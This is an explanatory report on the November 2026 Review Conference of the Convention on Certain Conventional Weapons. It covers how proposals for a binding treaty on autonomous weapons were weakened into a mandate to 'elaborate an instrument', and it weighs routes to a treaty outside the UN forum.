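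*New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* (2022), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the report's two main alternatives to the Geneva forum. Governments could negotiate independently of the UN, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Or they could work through the General Assembly, which started negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

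The cluster munitions treaty is the closest precedent. In November 2006 a CCW Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate on those weapons, and Norway invited willing governments to start a separate process. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

The clinic and Human Rights Watch named four features that help such processes produce strong treaties quickly: a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear and ambitious deadlines, and a commitment to inclusivity. The first two do the most to solve the problem in Geneva, because a government that opposes the project has less reason to attend, and if it does, the others can outvote it. Inclusivity was also disputed in 2022, when India and Russia tried to keep non-governmental organisations out of the CCW discussions.

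The usual objection is that a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the countries that build the weapons. 日本時事新聞 applies this argument to Japan. Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If none of them joined a protocol, Japan would have to obey it while its neighbours' weapons were not covered. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective only if all the states concerned took part, including those with advanced technology.

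Two earlier treaties lend this objection some support. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

But the objection also applies to a CCW protocol. The United States could let one pass by consensus and then never accept it. According to figures in 日本時事新聞, 17 of the convention's 128 parties had still not accepted the blinding-laser protocol by May 2026. The consensus rule ensures only that the military powers do not object to the text when states adopt it. In September 2026, avoiding their objections required removing many of the safeguards that campaigners wanted most.

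Docherty argued in 2022 that a treaty would help limit arms races by stigmatising the removal of human control, though stigma has not kept landmines and cluster munitions out of the war in Ukraine. A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva forum would affect its own members more reliably than other states. Its value would therefore depend heavily on whether supporters with large arms industries, such as France, Germany and Italy, were willing to join without the United States.

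### What governments asked for in November 2026

In September Human Rights Watch called the Review Conference "a decisive moment" at which states should adopt a mandate to begin negotiating new law. On 12 November it repeated the demand and warned of the danger to civilians if states failed to act. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) reported a call by a coalition of human rights groups the same day. An Amnesty International programme director said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

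On 22 October, 50 states also called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They included Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, but not the United Kingdom. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed setting a timetable for a binding instrument.

The formal proposals differed on the product, the deadline and the number of meeting days, as 日本時事新聞 found by comparing the conference papers.

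| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
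| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The American paper, dated 4 November, argued that governments could revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that careful use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. It proposed a five-year mandate ending with a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

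The point about speed is fair, because treaties often take years to enter into force, but the American timetable weakens it. The seven states wanted a complete draft protocol in 2027, about two years before the United States expected the first version of its voluntary document. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion.

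### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda as soon as the conference opened on Monday 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. It relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, and was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

Early in the week a clear majority backed the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". A hedged sentence now suggested that the result would mostly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

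On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

The supporters then conceded one point after another. The "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements". By about two in the morning on Saturday, the text on the screen no longer promised a treaty, only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither phrase.

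Other reports also single out Russia. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) appeared on Friday afternoon, before the last concessions. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, also reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well, for weakening the text earlier in the week, but attributes the last night's refusals only to Russia. The American delegation may not have needed to object by then, since under consensus a government can benefit from another's refusal.

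### Two more years

The conference finished just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, although 日本時事新聞 dates the decision to 20 November. The decision directs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also examine whether that law needs codifying and developing.

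The instrument's legal force is still undecided. The group's 2028 report must recommend a legal nature and form for it, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on the report by consensus, and the parties would then need consensus to act on it, so Russia or the United States could stop a treaty at either stage.

The new mandate goes further than the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the group could only formulate "elements", whereas it now has to write the instrument. But the word "elaborate" was already in the weak mandate of 2021, and encouraging language about legal form guarantees little. Under the 2023 mandate, the group had to take account of "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention" (United Nations, 2025), yet three years later the parties still could not agree to negotiate a protocol. The group also has less time, with twenty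 days of meetings over two years compared with thirty over the previous three.

The conference formally endorsed the September elements, which will be the basis for this work. The ICRC saw less substance in them than Human Rights Watch had suggested. In a working paper described by 日本時事新聞, it said that the group could not agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It also said that a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had broad support but was left out of the final text. France had found "clear prohibitions" in the same document, so governments may spend some of their twenty days disputing what they have already agreed.

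日本時事新聞 reports that the parties also never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, could not agree on the opening part of a final declaration, and did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. The final document does not name the states that objected. Russia blocked the agenda, which suggests that the forum's difficulties extend beyond autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", the Associated Press reported. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that "delaying the creation of a legally binding instrument puts civilians and humanity at risk". The conference failed by the standard Human Rights Watch had set in September, which was a mandate to begin negotiating new law. The outcome fits the criticism of the CCW in "An Agenda for Action" much better than it fits the organisation's hopes for the Review Conference.

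The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It still saw the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might view it favourably or unfavourably. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement".

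Tegmark's description is too harsh if the group writes detailed guidance that armies follow. It is more accurate for anyone who wants a treaty, because no government that opposed one had to change its position. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to act outside the CCW.

They do not have to wait until 2028 to do so, and a majority can also request an Article 8 conference at any time. But a government that hesitates to confront the military powers can now cite the expert group's next session, which begins on 1 March 2027, as a reason to give the Geneva forum another chance.
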